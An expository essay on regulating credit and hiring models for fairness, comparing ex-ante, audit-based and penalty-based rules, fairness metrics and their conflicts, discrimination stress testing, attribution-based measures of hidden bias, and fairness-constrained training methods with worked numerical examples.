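Gillis and colleagues use an invented example to compare ways of regulating. A lender chooses between a risky policy that lends to many people and a conservative one that lends only to very safe borrowers. They include a third policy, but it is worse for both sides and never gets chosen. The economy then turns out to be good or bad. The numbers below give the lender's profit and the regulator's *utility*, a score for how good the regulator considers the result.

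| | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's profit, risky policy | 6 | 2 |
| Lender's profit, conservative policy | 4 | 1 |
| Regulator's utility, risky policy | 5 | −1 |
| Regulator's utility, conservative policy | 2 | 2 |

One time in four, the training data show that the economy will certainly be bad. Otherwise the data are encouraging, and the chance of a good economy is two-thirds. The lender always prefers the risky policy. The regulator agrees when the data are encouraging, because the risky policy gives it 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 1 = 3 on average and the conservative one gives it 2. When the data are discouraging, the regulator prefers the conservative policy, which gives it 2, while the risky one gives it −1.

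The example is about defaults, but the bad outcome could also be a gap in approval rates that appears when the mix of applicants is unexpected. Let c be the regulator's cost of auditing a model. Checking inputs and outcomes costs nothing. The average results under each type of regulation are as follows.

| Regulation | Regulator's utility | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Ex-ante ban on the risky policy | 2 | 2.5 |
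| Harsh ex-post penalty for a bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ex-interim audit of every model | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The ban gains the regulator nothing overall, because it prevents good lending in a good economy as well as bad lending in a bad one. The harsh penalty has the same effect. It leaves the lender with −6 if it uses the risky policy in a bad economy. Even with encouraging data, the risky policy then earns the lender only 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 6 = 2 on average, while the conservative one earns 3. So the lender chooses the conservative policy even when the regulator would prefer the risky one.

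An audit before deployment lets the regulator allow the risky policy only when the data are encouraging. This avoids a loss of 3 points in a quarter of cases, or 0.75 points on average, so the audit is worth doing if it causes a loss of less than 0.75 points itself.

The triggered audit achieves the same result more cheaply. The regulator waits for a bad outcome, then checks whether the lender's training data justified the risky policy. The lender keeps its profit if they did and ends up with −6 if they didn't. The prospect of that loss is enough to make the lender choose as the regulator wants. Bad outcomes still happen in the quarter of cases where encouraging data are misleading, so the regulator pays for an audit only a quarter of the time. Triggered auditing is worthwhile for any c below 3.

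If the threat of an audit works, every lender that the regulator audits will be following the rules. The regulator still has to keep paying for audits that it knows will find nothing, because lenders would break the rules if it stopped. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator can commit to this, but a real agency with a tight budget would be tempted to skip the audits.

### How much depends on the penalty

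The ex-post rule does badly in the table because the penalty is too harsh. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a lighter one would work better. Suppose a penalised lender is left with 0 instead of −6. With encouraging data, the risky policy now earns the lender 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4 on average, more than the 3 it would get from the conservative policy. With discouraging data, the risky policy earns 0, less than the conservative policy's 1. The lender therefore chooses as the regulator wants in both cases, and the regulator gets the full 2.75 without auditing anyone. Any penalised payoff between −3 and 1 would have the same effect.

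Penalising outcomes can punish the lender for bad luck. In a quarter of cases, the lender does what the regulator wants but loses its profit of 2 because the economy turns bad anyway, which lowers its average profit from 3.75 to 3.25. This is a real objection, since most legal rules are meant to punish misconduct, not misfortune. But if the penalty is a fine, the money goes to the public, while the money spent on an audit is gone. The example therefore shows that a badly chosen penalty is worse than an audit, not that penalising outcomes is worse in general.

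A better case for audits appears when the data are less clear. In the original example, discouraging data mean that the economy will certainly be bad. Suppose instead that they leave a probability p of a good economy, and that a penalised lender is left with a payoff of x. The lender will choose the risky policy if:

6p + x(1 − p) > 4p + (1 − p)

The regulator wants the lender to do so only if 5p − (1 − p) > 2, which means p must be above 50%. The lender's threshold depends on the penalty.

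| Payoff left to a penalised lender | Lender takes the risk if the chance of a good economy is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| −1 | 50% |
| −6 | 78% |

A payoff of −1 makes the lender agree with the regulator whatever the data show. To find that number, the regulator needs to know the lender's profits but nothing about the model. It must also be able to make the lender lose money. Companies have *limited liability*, so their owners can't lose more than they invested, and a lender with little capital may have nothing left to take. If the lender's worst possible payoff is 0 and the chance of a good economy is 40%, it earns 2.4 on average from the risky policy and 2.2 from the conservative one. It chooses the risky policy, although the regulator would get 1.4 on average from that policy and 2 from the conservative one.

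Limited liability also makes the triggered audit ineffective. A lender that breaks the rule still earns 6 if the economy is good, because the audit happens only after a bad outcome. An audit before deployment works regardless of how much the lender can afford to lose, because the regulator can block the model.

Penalties also have to be larger if bad outcomes often go unnoticed, as discrimination often does. If the regulator notices only one bad outcome in five, it must leave a penalised lender with −13 to have the same effect as a certain −1. The triggered audit handles this problem better because it penalises only guilty lenders, so the regulator can make the penalty very harsh without deterring the others from reasonable risks. In the original example, the threat of −6 still works as long as the regulator notices more than one bad outcome in eight.

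Finally, a penalty deters only lenders who think they might have to pay it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) prove that charging AI developers for any harm their products cause the public leads to the best possible result if developers and the public agree about the risks, but not if developers are more optimistic. In the lending example, a lender that faces a payoff of −1 and thinks the chance of a good economy is 60% will take the risk even if the true chance is 40%. Charging optimists more would not solve this, because they would pretend to be pessimists.

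Guerreiro and colleagues propose that when the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator should allow only a limited release, then use the results to decide whether to approve the product or withdraw it. This works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. But they measure success by society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares, so their analysis can't measure the harm done when a regulator overestimates the risk.

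### When each stage works best

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations in choosing between preventing harm and penalising it afterwards: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. In lending and hiring, firms know more about their models than regulators do, which favours penalties after the fact. But few victims sue, which favours checks beforehand. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he argues that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators misjudge risks and wrongdoers often escape paying.

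An examiner can check a list of inputs in an afternoon, while auditing a complex model may require access to the training data and staff who can work with them. Ex-ante rules therefore make sense when the data are hard to obtain. They also make sense when the input is itself the problem, for example because using it would invade people's privacy or a leak of the stored data would be dangerous. If the regulator can audit only some firms, it can choose those with bad outcomes. The regulator must be able to see those outcomes, so this approach suits mortgage lending, where lenders report detailed records, better than hiring.

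Gillis and colleagues think penalising outcomes may be enough if future applicants will closely resemble the people in the training data. They recommend ex-interim rules when conditions are likely to change. But a test before deployment also less accurately predicts what will happen to applicants when conditions change.

How much worse the results get depends on what the test measures. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when the share of good borrowers in a group changes but good and bad borrowers otherwise look the same as before. Suppose a model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. At first 70% of each group would repay, so the model approves 69% of each. Then a factory closes, and only 40% of applicants from group B would repay. The model now approves 48% of them, and the adverse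 impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.70. It still approves 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in each group, so a regulator that tested the model before deployment and again after the closure would find equal error rates both times but equal selection rates only the first time.

The model can change too, particularly if the firm rents it from another company. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models from five providers whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth had the same name but favoured founders from elite universities only about four-fifths as much as before. The replacement models also favoured those founders, but by different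 amounts. University isn't a protected characteristic, and investing in startups isn't lending, but a regulator would face the same problem. A test before deployment could correctly identify the direction of a model's bias, but its estimate of the size could be wrong a year later. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, which is difficult because providers promised at most six months' notice of changes, and sometimes none.

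The harder it is to repair the harm a model does, the stronger the case for checking it before deployment. A bank can withdraw a bad model in a day, but it can't easily find the people it wrongly refused or make up for the years they could have spent running a business. A limited release is a good compromise if the regulator can stop the product afterwards. If the regulator can't, Guerreiro and colleagues find that a trial is pointless because nobody can act on the results. The regulator then has to decide at the start whether the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm.

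**How well the regulator understands the model.** Examiners often have to work from a simplified description of a complex model, and a bad description can make an audit useless. In the lending example, the risky and conservative policies both predict repayment more precisely than the third one. A summary that included only each policy's precision could make these two look the same, even though the lender and regulator disagree only about which of them to choose.

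A regulator can act before a model is used by allowing only models simple enough to understand completely. According to *Unpacking the Black Box*, this is worthwhile only if simple models predict nearly as well as complex ones, or if the firm's aims are very different from the regulator's. In a simulation with real credit records, an unregulated lender approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple model reduced the gap by only one point and made its predictions considerably worse. The gap nearly disappeared, with little loss of accuracy, when the lender could use a complex model but the regulator checked the variables most closely related to differences between the groups. However, the simulated regulator knew which disparity to look for, and a check designed for one kind of misconduct may miss another.

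## Writing a test for model outputs

A regulator that wants to test models for fairness before release must specify which output to examine, how to measure a gap, which groups to compare, whose applications to use in the test, which cut-off to assume and how large a gap to allow. Any of these choices can change whether a model passes, so if the rule leaves one open, firms will choose the option that lets their model pass.

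### Outputs and measures

One lending model can produce a score, a recommendation to approve or refuse, and an interest rate, which need different tests. A lender could approve 60% of both groups, for a perfect adverse impact ratio of 1, while charging one group 9% interest and the other 12%. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) study loan pricing by comparing the whole range of prices each group would get. They don't use the four-fifths guideline, because a price has no pass rate.

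For scores and recommendations, a rule-maker can choose among these measures:

| Measure | Formula for groups A and B | Needs a cut-off? | Needs repayment records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | SR(B) / SR(A) | Yes | No |
| Standardised mean difference | (m(A) − m(B)) / s | No | No |
| Equal error rates | TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B) | Yes | Yes |
| Equal precision | PPV(A) = PPV(B) | Yes | Yes |
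| Calibration | Of people with score s, the share who repay is s in both groups | No | Yes |

An applicant clears the model by scoring at or above the cut-off. A group's *selection rate* (SR) is the share of its applicants who clear. Its average score is m, and its standard deviation, s, measures how widely scores spread around that average. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good borrowers who clear, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of future defaulters who clear. *Precision* (PPV) is the share of cleared applicants who go on to repay. Calibration applies to scores that express a chance of repayment. For example, 80% of people with a score of 80% should repay, whatever their group.

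The standardised mean difference seems the natural measure for a score because it needs no cut-off. In the running example, suppose everyone in the top band scores 90, and everyone in the next three bands scores 70, 50 and 20 respectively. Group A then averages 63.5 and group B averages 60. The standard deviation is about 23, so the standardised difference is 3.5/23, or about 0.15.

But an average includes applicants no lender would approve. Suppose the developer raises the scores of the 160 applicants in B's bottom band from 20 to 39. B's average rises to 63 and the standardised difference falls to about 0.02, but no more applicants from B clear a cut-off of 40, 60 or 80.

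Calibration has a different weakness, which is that a calibrated score can hide large differences between applicants. Suppose half of B's applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half have a 65% chance, but the lender doesn't collect the records that would tell them apart. It scores them all at 80%, and the score is calibrated because 80% of them do repay. The bank in the van example needs a chance above 84%, so it would refuse them all, including the half with a 95% chance of repaying.

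### The same model at two cut-offs

In the running example, the same model fails the four-fifths guideline at a cut-off of 80 (a ratio of 0.67) and passes at 60 (0.90). A rule on scores that uses this ratio therefore has to name a cut-off or a range of cut-offs.

The pattern isn't peculiar to these numbers. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width but different averages, the ratio falls steadily as the cut-off rises. With a standardised mean difference of 0.3, it behaves like this:

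| Share of A that clears | Share of B that clears | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.57 |

Choosy employers and cautious lenders will therefore tend to fail a test that others pass with the same software.

The result also depends on whether the rule counts approvals or refusals. At a cut-off of 80, the lender refuses 70% of A and 80% of B, so B's refusal rate is 1.14 times A's. At a cut-off of 60, it refuses 40% of A and 46% of B, a ratio of 1.15. The disparity in refusals is almost the same at both cut-offs, but the higher one fails the four-fifths guideline, which compares approval rates, and the lower one passes comfortably.

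A sensible rule would test every cut-off that users of the model are likely to choose. If scores within each band are evenly spread, the model in the running example passes at any cut-off from 40 to 72 and fails between 72 and 80. The regulator could approve it for cut-offs from 40 to 72, and a lender that wanted a cut-off of 80 would need another model. This works only if somebody checks that the lender stays within the approved range. When a hiring tool produces scores, New York City's bias audits use the median score as the cut-off, which is simple but reveals little about an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

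### Why the measures conflict

It would be convenient to require equal error rates and equal precision together, but usually no model can satisfy both. The reason is arithmetic. Let p be a group's *base rate*, the share of its applicants who would repay. Then:

FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take a lender to new businesses, where failure is common. Half of A's applicants would repay and 30% of B's would. In both groups, the model clears 70% of the good borrowers, and 80% of those who clear repay. With 2,000 applicants from each group, the numbers are:

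| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 1,000 | 600 |
| Would repay, and clear | 700 | 420 |
| Would default | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Would default, but clear | 175 | 105 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Selection rate | 43.75% | 26.25% |

Applicants from group A who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan as those from group B. The adverse impact ratio is 0.60, so the model also fails the four-fifths guideline.

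Closing one gap between the groups opens another. To raise B's false positive rate to 17.5% while keeping its true positive rate at 70%, the lender would have to clear 245 future defaulters from B. Then 37% of the people cleared from B would default, compared with 20% of those cleared from A. To equalise selection rates, the lender would have to clear 875 people from B, of whom at most 600 would repay.

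*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, states the general result that equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration cannot all hold when base rates differ. The formula does allow equal precision and equal error rates if the model predicts perfectly, because precision is then 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups. The conflict also shrinks as base rates converge. With base rates of 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 17.5% and 14.3%, a gap that a rule with some tolerance could allow.

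The choice of measure depends largely on how much the rule-maker trusts the records. Error rates, precision and calibration are all measured against recorded repayment. If the records are biased, as arrest records may be when police watch one neighbourhood more closely, a model can score well on all three by reproducing the bias. Requiring equal selection rates avoids that problem but ignores real differences in risk. In practice, an examiner can compare error rates only for people who once got a loan, a problem known as selective labels.

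### Groups and comparable applicants

An examiner who compares men with women, and then Black applicants with white ones, can miss a large disparity, a problem researchers call *fairness gerrymandering*. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the model clears 70 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 70 Black women. It clears half of the applicants of each sex and half of each race, so both comparisons give a ratio of 1. But it clears white women and Black men less than half as often as white men and Black women.

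The sample needed to test every combination of characteristics grows quickly. Five characteristics with two values each produce 32 combinations. Detecting a gap between 30% and 20% takes about 290 people per combination, so the examiner would need over 9,000 applicants whose characteristics are all known. There would be 496 pairs to compare, and at the 5% significance level about 25 of them would show a significant difference by chance even if the model treated everyone alike. A rule that covers combinations should therefore list the ones that matter most, or use a stricter significance level and a bigger sample.

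The rule-maker must also decide which applicants are comparable. US courts ask whether a lender treated "similarly situated" people differently, and Gillis and Spiess find little guidance on what that means. Suppose the running example's lender, with its cut-off of 80, got these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 250 of 500 clear | 125 of 250 clear |
| Low income | 50 of 500 clear | 75 of 750 clear |
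| All | 300 of 1,000 clear | 200 of 1,000 clear |

The ratio of the groups' clearance rates is 0.67 overall but 1 among people with similar incomes, because the model clears half of the high earners and a tenth of the low earners in each group. The model therefore passes only if the rule allows the examiner to adjust for income.

Adjusting for income in a lending test is easy to defend, but each extra adjustment makes a finding of disparity less likely. Gillis and Spiess point out that if people count as similar only when they match on everything that predicts default, the algorithm by definition never treats similar people differently. Lawmakers or regulators therefore have to choose the adjustments, because statistics can't determine them.

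### Stress testing on chosen applicants

Even with the measure and groups settled, the examiner needs data to run the model on. Reading the model isn't a good substitute for running it. Gillis and Spiess simulated mortgage applicants based on 1990 data from the Boston area, and trained the same kind of model on ten samples from one population. The models used considerably different variables from sample to sample, although their predictions for each racial group looked much alike. An examiner who judged the models by their variables could have reached different conclusions about each one, even though they were practically the same.

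Banning suspicious variables didn't do much either. When Gillis and Spiess removed race from the inputs, much of the gap in predicted default remained. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap shrank but didn't close. They simulated the defaults, so their results illustrate what can happen but don't measure the size of the gaps at real lenders.

They propose *discrimination stress testing*, modeled on the tests that US bank regulators introduced in 2009. In those tests, the Federal Reserve invents an economic scenario, and banks report how they would cope. To test for discrimination, the regulator would assemble a set of applicants, run each lender's model on them before the model is released, and compare the results for each group. The regulator would record the applicants' race, so lenders that don't collect it could still take the test.

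A test's result depends heavily on which applicants it includes. Gillis and Spiess applied one model to two parts of their simulated Boston population. Its predictions for the racial groups were very similar in the more rural part but quite different in Suffolk County, which covers more urban areas. This happened because race was related differently to the other facts about applicants in the two parts.

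A regulator that wants to compare lenders should test their models on the same applicants. To learn how a lender will affect the towns where it operates, the regulator should use applicants from those towns, because a model could pass on a national sample but do badly in the one city where the lender works. No test on imaginary applicants can reveal *redlining*, where a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods, because the people it avoids never reach the model.

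Gillis and Spiess also want the regulator to keep the test sample secret and change it from time to time, as the Federal Reserve does with details of its bank tests. Otherwise a lender could tune its model to show a small gap on those applicants. But secrecy also prevents an honest lender from checking in advance whether it will pass. Publishing a practice sample from the same population would reduce that problem.

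The last thing to set is the tolerance. The rule should limit the size of the gap rather than rely on a significance test, because a regulator with a large enough sample will find a significant gap in almost any model. With half a million test applicants from each group, selection rates of 30% and 29.8% would differ significantly at the 5% level. The rule should use statistics only to make sure that the sample is large enough to measure the gap.

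### Explaining a complex model with a few variables

A stress test shows how large a gap is, but the regulator may also want to control what causes it. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, the regulator does this through an *explainer*, a short formula that approximates the lender's model.

A hiring example illustrates the limits of an explainer. Suppose a manager's model scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their employment. If the company can see only a summary of how the model treats degrees, it can control that part completely, but the manager can penalise employment gaps as much as he likes. If women have more gaps than men, the scores may still disadvantage women. The company would do better with a summary of how the model treats employment gaps, even if degrees account for more of the variation in scores.

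In their credit experiment, the explainer uses five variables. The regulator finds the weights β that make a simple sum of those variables come as close as possible to the lender's score f(x), and requires the weights to equal its own targets β*. The lender's adjusted score is then:

adjusted score = f(x) + (β₁* − β₁)x₁ + … + (β₅* − β₅)x₅

The constant term works the same way. The adjustment changes only what the five variables can describe and leaves the rest of the model as the lender designed it.

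Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the files to predict from 518 variables who would repay without defaulting over the next two years, and tested them on the other 20%. They inferred minority status from names and addresses but never gave it to the models as an input. An applicant passed if the predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

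| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, explainer uses the best predictors of repayment | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, explainer uses the best predictors of group | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

According to the paper's introduction, the simple model changes the gap by only one percentage point, but in these results it cuts the gap by 2.8 points. The simple model still does worse than either restricted complex model on every measure in the table. The last row shows the *targeted explainer*, built from the variables most closely related to group membership.

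The targeted explainer brings the approval gap close to zero, but it raises the prediction error by 10%, more than half of the 18% increase that comes with the simple model. The gap is also near zero only at a cut-off of 85%. Average scores still differ by four points, so a lender that chose another cut-off might well find a gap again.

The regulator also needs to know a lot. Blattner and colleagues assume that it knows how the data behave, and they calculate its target weights from the complex model it would choose itself. An agency that can build such a model has less need for a simple summary. If the examiner knows everyone's group, the best explainer uses group membership directly, according to the 2024 version of *Unpacking the Black Box*, which amounts to comparing average scores. Targeted explainers are therefore most useful when an examiner knows which variables tend to differ between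 groups but not which group each applicant belongs to.

### Equal outputs from different criteria

A model can pass a test of selection rates while using different criteria for two groups. Suppose it approves the 30% of group A with the highest incomes and the 30% of group B who have been in their jobs longest. The ratio of selection rates is 1, but a pay rise helps only applicants from A. *MESD* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a credit model rewards income in one group and penalises debt in another, so the two groups learn different lessons about how to get approved. In its experiments, training methods designed to equalise outcomes didn't remove such differences.

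Researchers check whether a model applies different criteria to different groups by comparing *attributions*, which divide a model's score among the inputs that produced it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a test in which a second model predicts people's group from their attributions. Accurate predictions may mean that the first model applies different criteria to each group, or only that the groups have different incomes. A model that adds one point per $1,000 of income for everybody will attribute more points to income in the richer group, and the second model will use that difference to predict the group.

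Comparing people with similar finances should avoid this. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, do so in four steps:

1. Match each person with someone from the other group who has the same actual outcome and the most similar finances.
2. Calculate both people's attributions relative to the same baseline, the average person with the first one's group and outcome.
3. Rescale each set of attributions to the same length, so that only the proportions matter.
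4. Halve the distance between the two sets, which gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite).

A pair with the same prediction but clearly different attributions counts as hidden bias. Popoola and Sheppard tested ordinary training, five existing fairness methods and their own, which penalises differences in attributions during training. They used 2024 US mortgage records, 1994 US census data on who earned over $50,000, a small German credit dataset and invented data. The error-rate gap in this table is either the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates, whichever is larger.

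| Data | Training method | Error-rate gap (points) | People with hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Ordinary | 0.6 | 51% |
| Mortgages | Attribution penalty | 0.8 | 1% |
| Census | Existing fairness constraint | 4.8 | 93% |
| Census | Attribution penalty | 6.2 | 1% |
| Invented | Ordinary | 4.9 | 39% |
| Invented | Attribution penalty | 1.9 | 30% |

The mortgage result supports the paper's claim that outcome-fair models hide bias, because a model with almost equal error rates appears to judge half of the applicants by different criteria. The other results give the claim weaker support, because several of the supposedly fair models also had unequal outputs. On the German data, three fairness methods left about 90% of people with hidden bias, but the resulting models had error-rate gaps of 18 to 34 points, so an ordinary output test would have flagged them.

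A more serious problem is that the score can indicate hidden bias where there is none. Suppose a model adds income and savings, in thousands of dollars, with the same weights for everyone. The baseline person has 50 of each. An applicant from A has an income of 52 and savings of 50, and the matched applicant from B has 50 and 52. Their totals are the same and their finances are nearly identical, but the first applicant's advantage over the baseline comes entirely from income and the second's entirely from savings. After rescaling, the attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and half the distance between them is 0.71, which is worse than the average for any model in the study.

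Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can affect the score, and say that good matches limit the effect. The example shows that even close matches can fail when both people are near the average. The measure may also have another problem. In the invented data, the true outcome depended only on financial facts unrelated to group, and the ordinary model predicted it almost perfectly, but the method still classified 39% of people as victims of hidden bias.

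They also report that consistent criteria may produce equal outcomes as a by-product. On the German data, adding only the attribution penalty to ordinary training cut the error-rate gap from 26 points to exactly zero. But the model's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 0.8235, the same as if it had approved everyone. In that data 70% of people were good risks, so approving everyone gives a precision of 0.7, a true positive rate of 1 and an F1 score of 2 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.7 = 0.8235. Approving everyone also closes the error-rate gap, so the penalty may have just stopped the model from distinguishing between applicants.

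In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), Popoola and Sheppard try another training penalty, which compares each person's attributions against baselines for different groups. They report much smaller differences in attributions than with six other methods, at competitive accuracy. This shows that developers can train a model to do well on an attribution measure, but not whether the measure captures unfair treatment.

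Their survey argues that an examiner who can only feed inputs to a model and read its outputs can never certify that the model uses fair criteria. A firm could build a model that behaves well on the examiner's cases and badly on real applicants. This is a good argument against certificates, but such deception works only if the model can distinguish the examiner's cases from real ones. Testing on a secret sample of realistic applicants makes that much harder, and so does letting the examiner keep a copy of the model the firm will use.

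These studies give only modest support to rules on training. A model is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, so if it applies different criteria to two groups, some possible applicants will get different outputs. In the example of income and job tenure, an examiner could add $10,000 to everyone's income and see that scores rise in A but not in B. This still tests outputs, but it covers more than selection rates. If a firm fails the test, the developer will probably have to change the training, because on the German data a penalty on unequal error rates left the share of people with hidden bias at about 71%. A regulator could still require firms to pass the test and let them choose how. The regulator shouldn't yet set a legal limit on differences in attributions, since a model that treats everyone alike could exceed it.

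## Building a fairness condition into training

A lender whose model fails a fairness test can repair the training data (pre-processing), change how it trains the model (in-processing), or adjust the scores and cut-offs afterwards (post-processing). All three require data on who belongs to which group, but at different times.

Pre-processing uses the group data before training. Suppose 60 of 100 past borrowers from group A repaid, but only 40 of 100 from group B. If repayment were unrelated to group, 50 from each would have repaid. A method called reweighting therefore counts each A borrower who repaid as 50/60 of a person and each B borrower who repaid as 50/40, and adjusts the defaulters the same way. The lender then trains its model as usual. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) reports tests in which models trained on reweighted data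 often still had substantial disparities.

Post-processing uses group data when the lender makes the decision, because it usually gives each group its own cut-off. In-processing needs group data only during training. The law may restrict either use. Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that post-processing works for a firm that rents a model and can't retrain it.

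### A limit on the gap

Ordinary training looks for the model h that makes the fewest mistakes. In-processing adds a condition:

minimise error(h), subject to |SR(A) − SR(B)| ≤ ε

Here error(h) is the share of applicants the model gets wrong, SR is a group's selection rate, and ε is the largest gap allowed. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and knows only their income and the length of their credit history. Within each row of this table, both groups repay at the same rate.

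| Applicants | From A | From B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long history | 400 | 250 | 90% |
| High income, short history | 250 | 100 | 60% |
| Low income, long history | 150 | 300 | 40% |
| Low income, short history | 200 | 350 | 10% |

The model doesn't know anyone's group, so it has to approve or refuse each row as a whole. If refusing a good borrower and approving a defaulter count as equally bad, the best model depends on ε as follows:

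| Largest gap allowed | Rows approved | A approved | B approved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points or more | Both high-income rows | 65% | 35% | 22% |
| 15 to 29 points | High income, long history | 40% | 25% | 25.5% |
| Under 15 points | Both long-history rows | 55% | 55% | 30% |

Tightening the limit from 30 points to 15 cuts group B's approvals from 350 to 250, because the most accurate way to narrow the gap is to refuse more people. Group B gains only when the limit falls below 15. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites similar results from research on real image and text models, in which fairness methods narrowed gaps by making performance worse for every group, or for the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

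### Turning the limit into a price

Training algorithms handle prices more easily than strict limits, so developers often replace the limit with a penalty:

minimise error(h) + λ × (gap(h) − ε)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the gap counts relative to error. At λ = 0.25, narrowing the gap by four points offsets one extra point of error. In the example, moving from the first model to the second adds 3.5 points of error and removes 15 points of gap, so training favors the second model once λ exceeds 3.5/15, or about 0.23. Moving to the third adds another 4.5 points of error and removes the remaining 15 points of gap, which requires λ above 4.5/15, or 0.30. Training therefore still selects the first model at λ = 0.2 but selects the third, which has no gap, at λ = 0.35.

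A developer can fix λ in advance or let an algorithm adjust it until the model meets the limit. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found that results with a fixed λ were sensitive to its value, which they had to tune in preliminary runs. A regulator should therefore set ε rather than λ, because the effect of λ depends on the data.

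### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues find λ through a game between two players, which are both parts of the algorithm. One sets the price of the gap and the other trains models. The method is called a reduction because it turns the fairness problem into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted examples. With a limit of 10 points, it would work roughly like this for the lender above:

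1. The pricing player starts with no net price on either group. The training player produces the ordinary model, which has a gap of 30 points.
2. The gap is over the limit, so the pricing player raises λ, say to 0.25. Because the groups are the same size, each approval from A now costs an extra 2λ, or half a mistake, and each approval from B earns half a mistake back.
3. The algorithm converts these costs into weights. A's good borrowers and B's defaulters now count as 0.5 each, and A's defaulters and B's good borrowers as 1.5 each.
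4. The training player retrains. Among applicants with a high income and short history, the good borrowers now have a total weight of 165 and the defaulters 170, so the new model refuses them all. The gap falls to 15 points.
5. The pricing player raises λ again. Once it passes 0.30, the model approves both long-history rows and the gap disappears. The pricing player then lowers λ.
6. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its choice. The method returns a mixture of the models it trained.

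In this case, the lender randomly assigns each applicant to the second model about two-thirds of the time and to the third model otherwise. This gives a gap of 10 points and an error of 27%, compared with 30% for the best single model within the limit. But people with a low income and a long history would get a loan one time in three, depending on which model they were assigned, and that would be hard to justify to those who were refused.

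Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that trains a model at each of many settings of the penalties for unfairness and picks one. It performed about as well on new data, but it is practical only with few groups. With four groups, it must search over three penalties at once for equal selection rates and six for equal error rates. Their guarantee of the lowest possible error assumes that each round of training produces the best possible model. Kliachkin and colleagues report that no existing algorithm offers guarantees for constrained training of neural networks in general.

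*Adversarial debiasing* trains two models together. One predicts repayment, and the other, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output. The training algorithm penalises the first model whenever the adversary predicts the group correctly. This method has no ε to set, so the developer has to adjust the penalty's strength and measure the gap afterwards.

### What the constraints cost in accuracy

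In the 2018 tests, most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on Dutch census data. Newer results vary more. Kliachkin and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict which people in Oklahoma earned over $50,000, and compared the results for white people with those for everyone else. The two methods they judged the best compromise both adjust λ during training.

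| Training method | Error on new data | Gap in selection rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20.9% | 19.6 |
| Adjusted λ, with smoothing | 22.3% | 16.6 |
| Adjusted λ, without smoothing | 24.4% | 11.6 |

The actual gap in the data was about 10 points, so the unconstrained model nearly doubled it. The constraints may have reduced the model's gap so little because they applied to the groups' average prediction loss, not to selection rates. The extra 1.4 points of error in the second row is smaller than the variation between runs of the unconstrained model.

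The largest comparison, *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), applied seven methods, four of them in-processing, to 136 combinations of dataset and protected characteristic. No method was consistently best. Many changed the measures of fairness and accuracy by 0.01 or less, and larger gains in fairness often came with a loss of accuracy. This trade-off was often especially sharp for adversarial debiasing.

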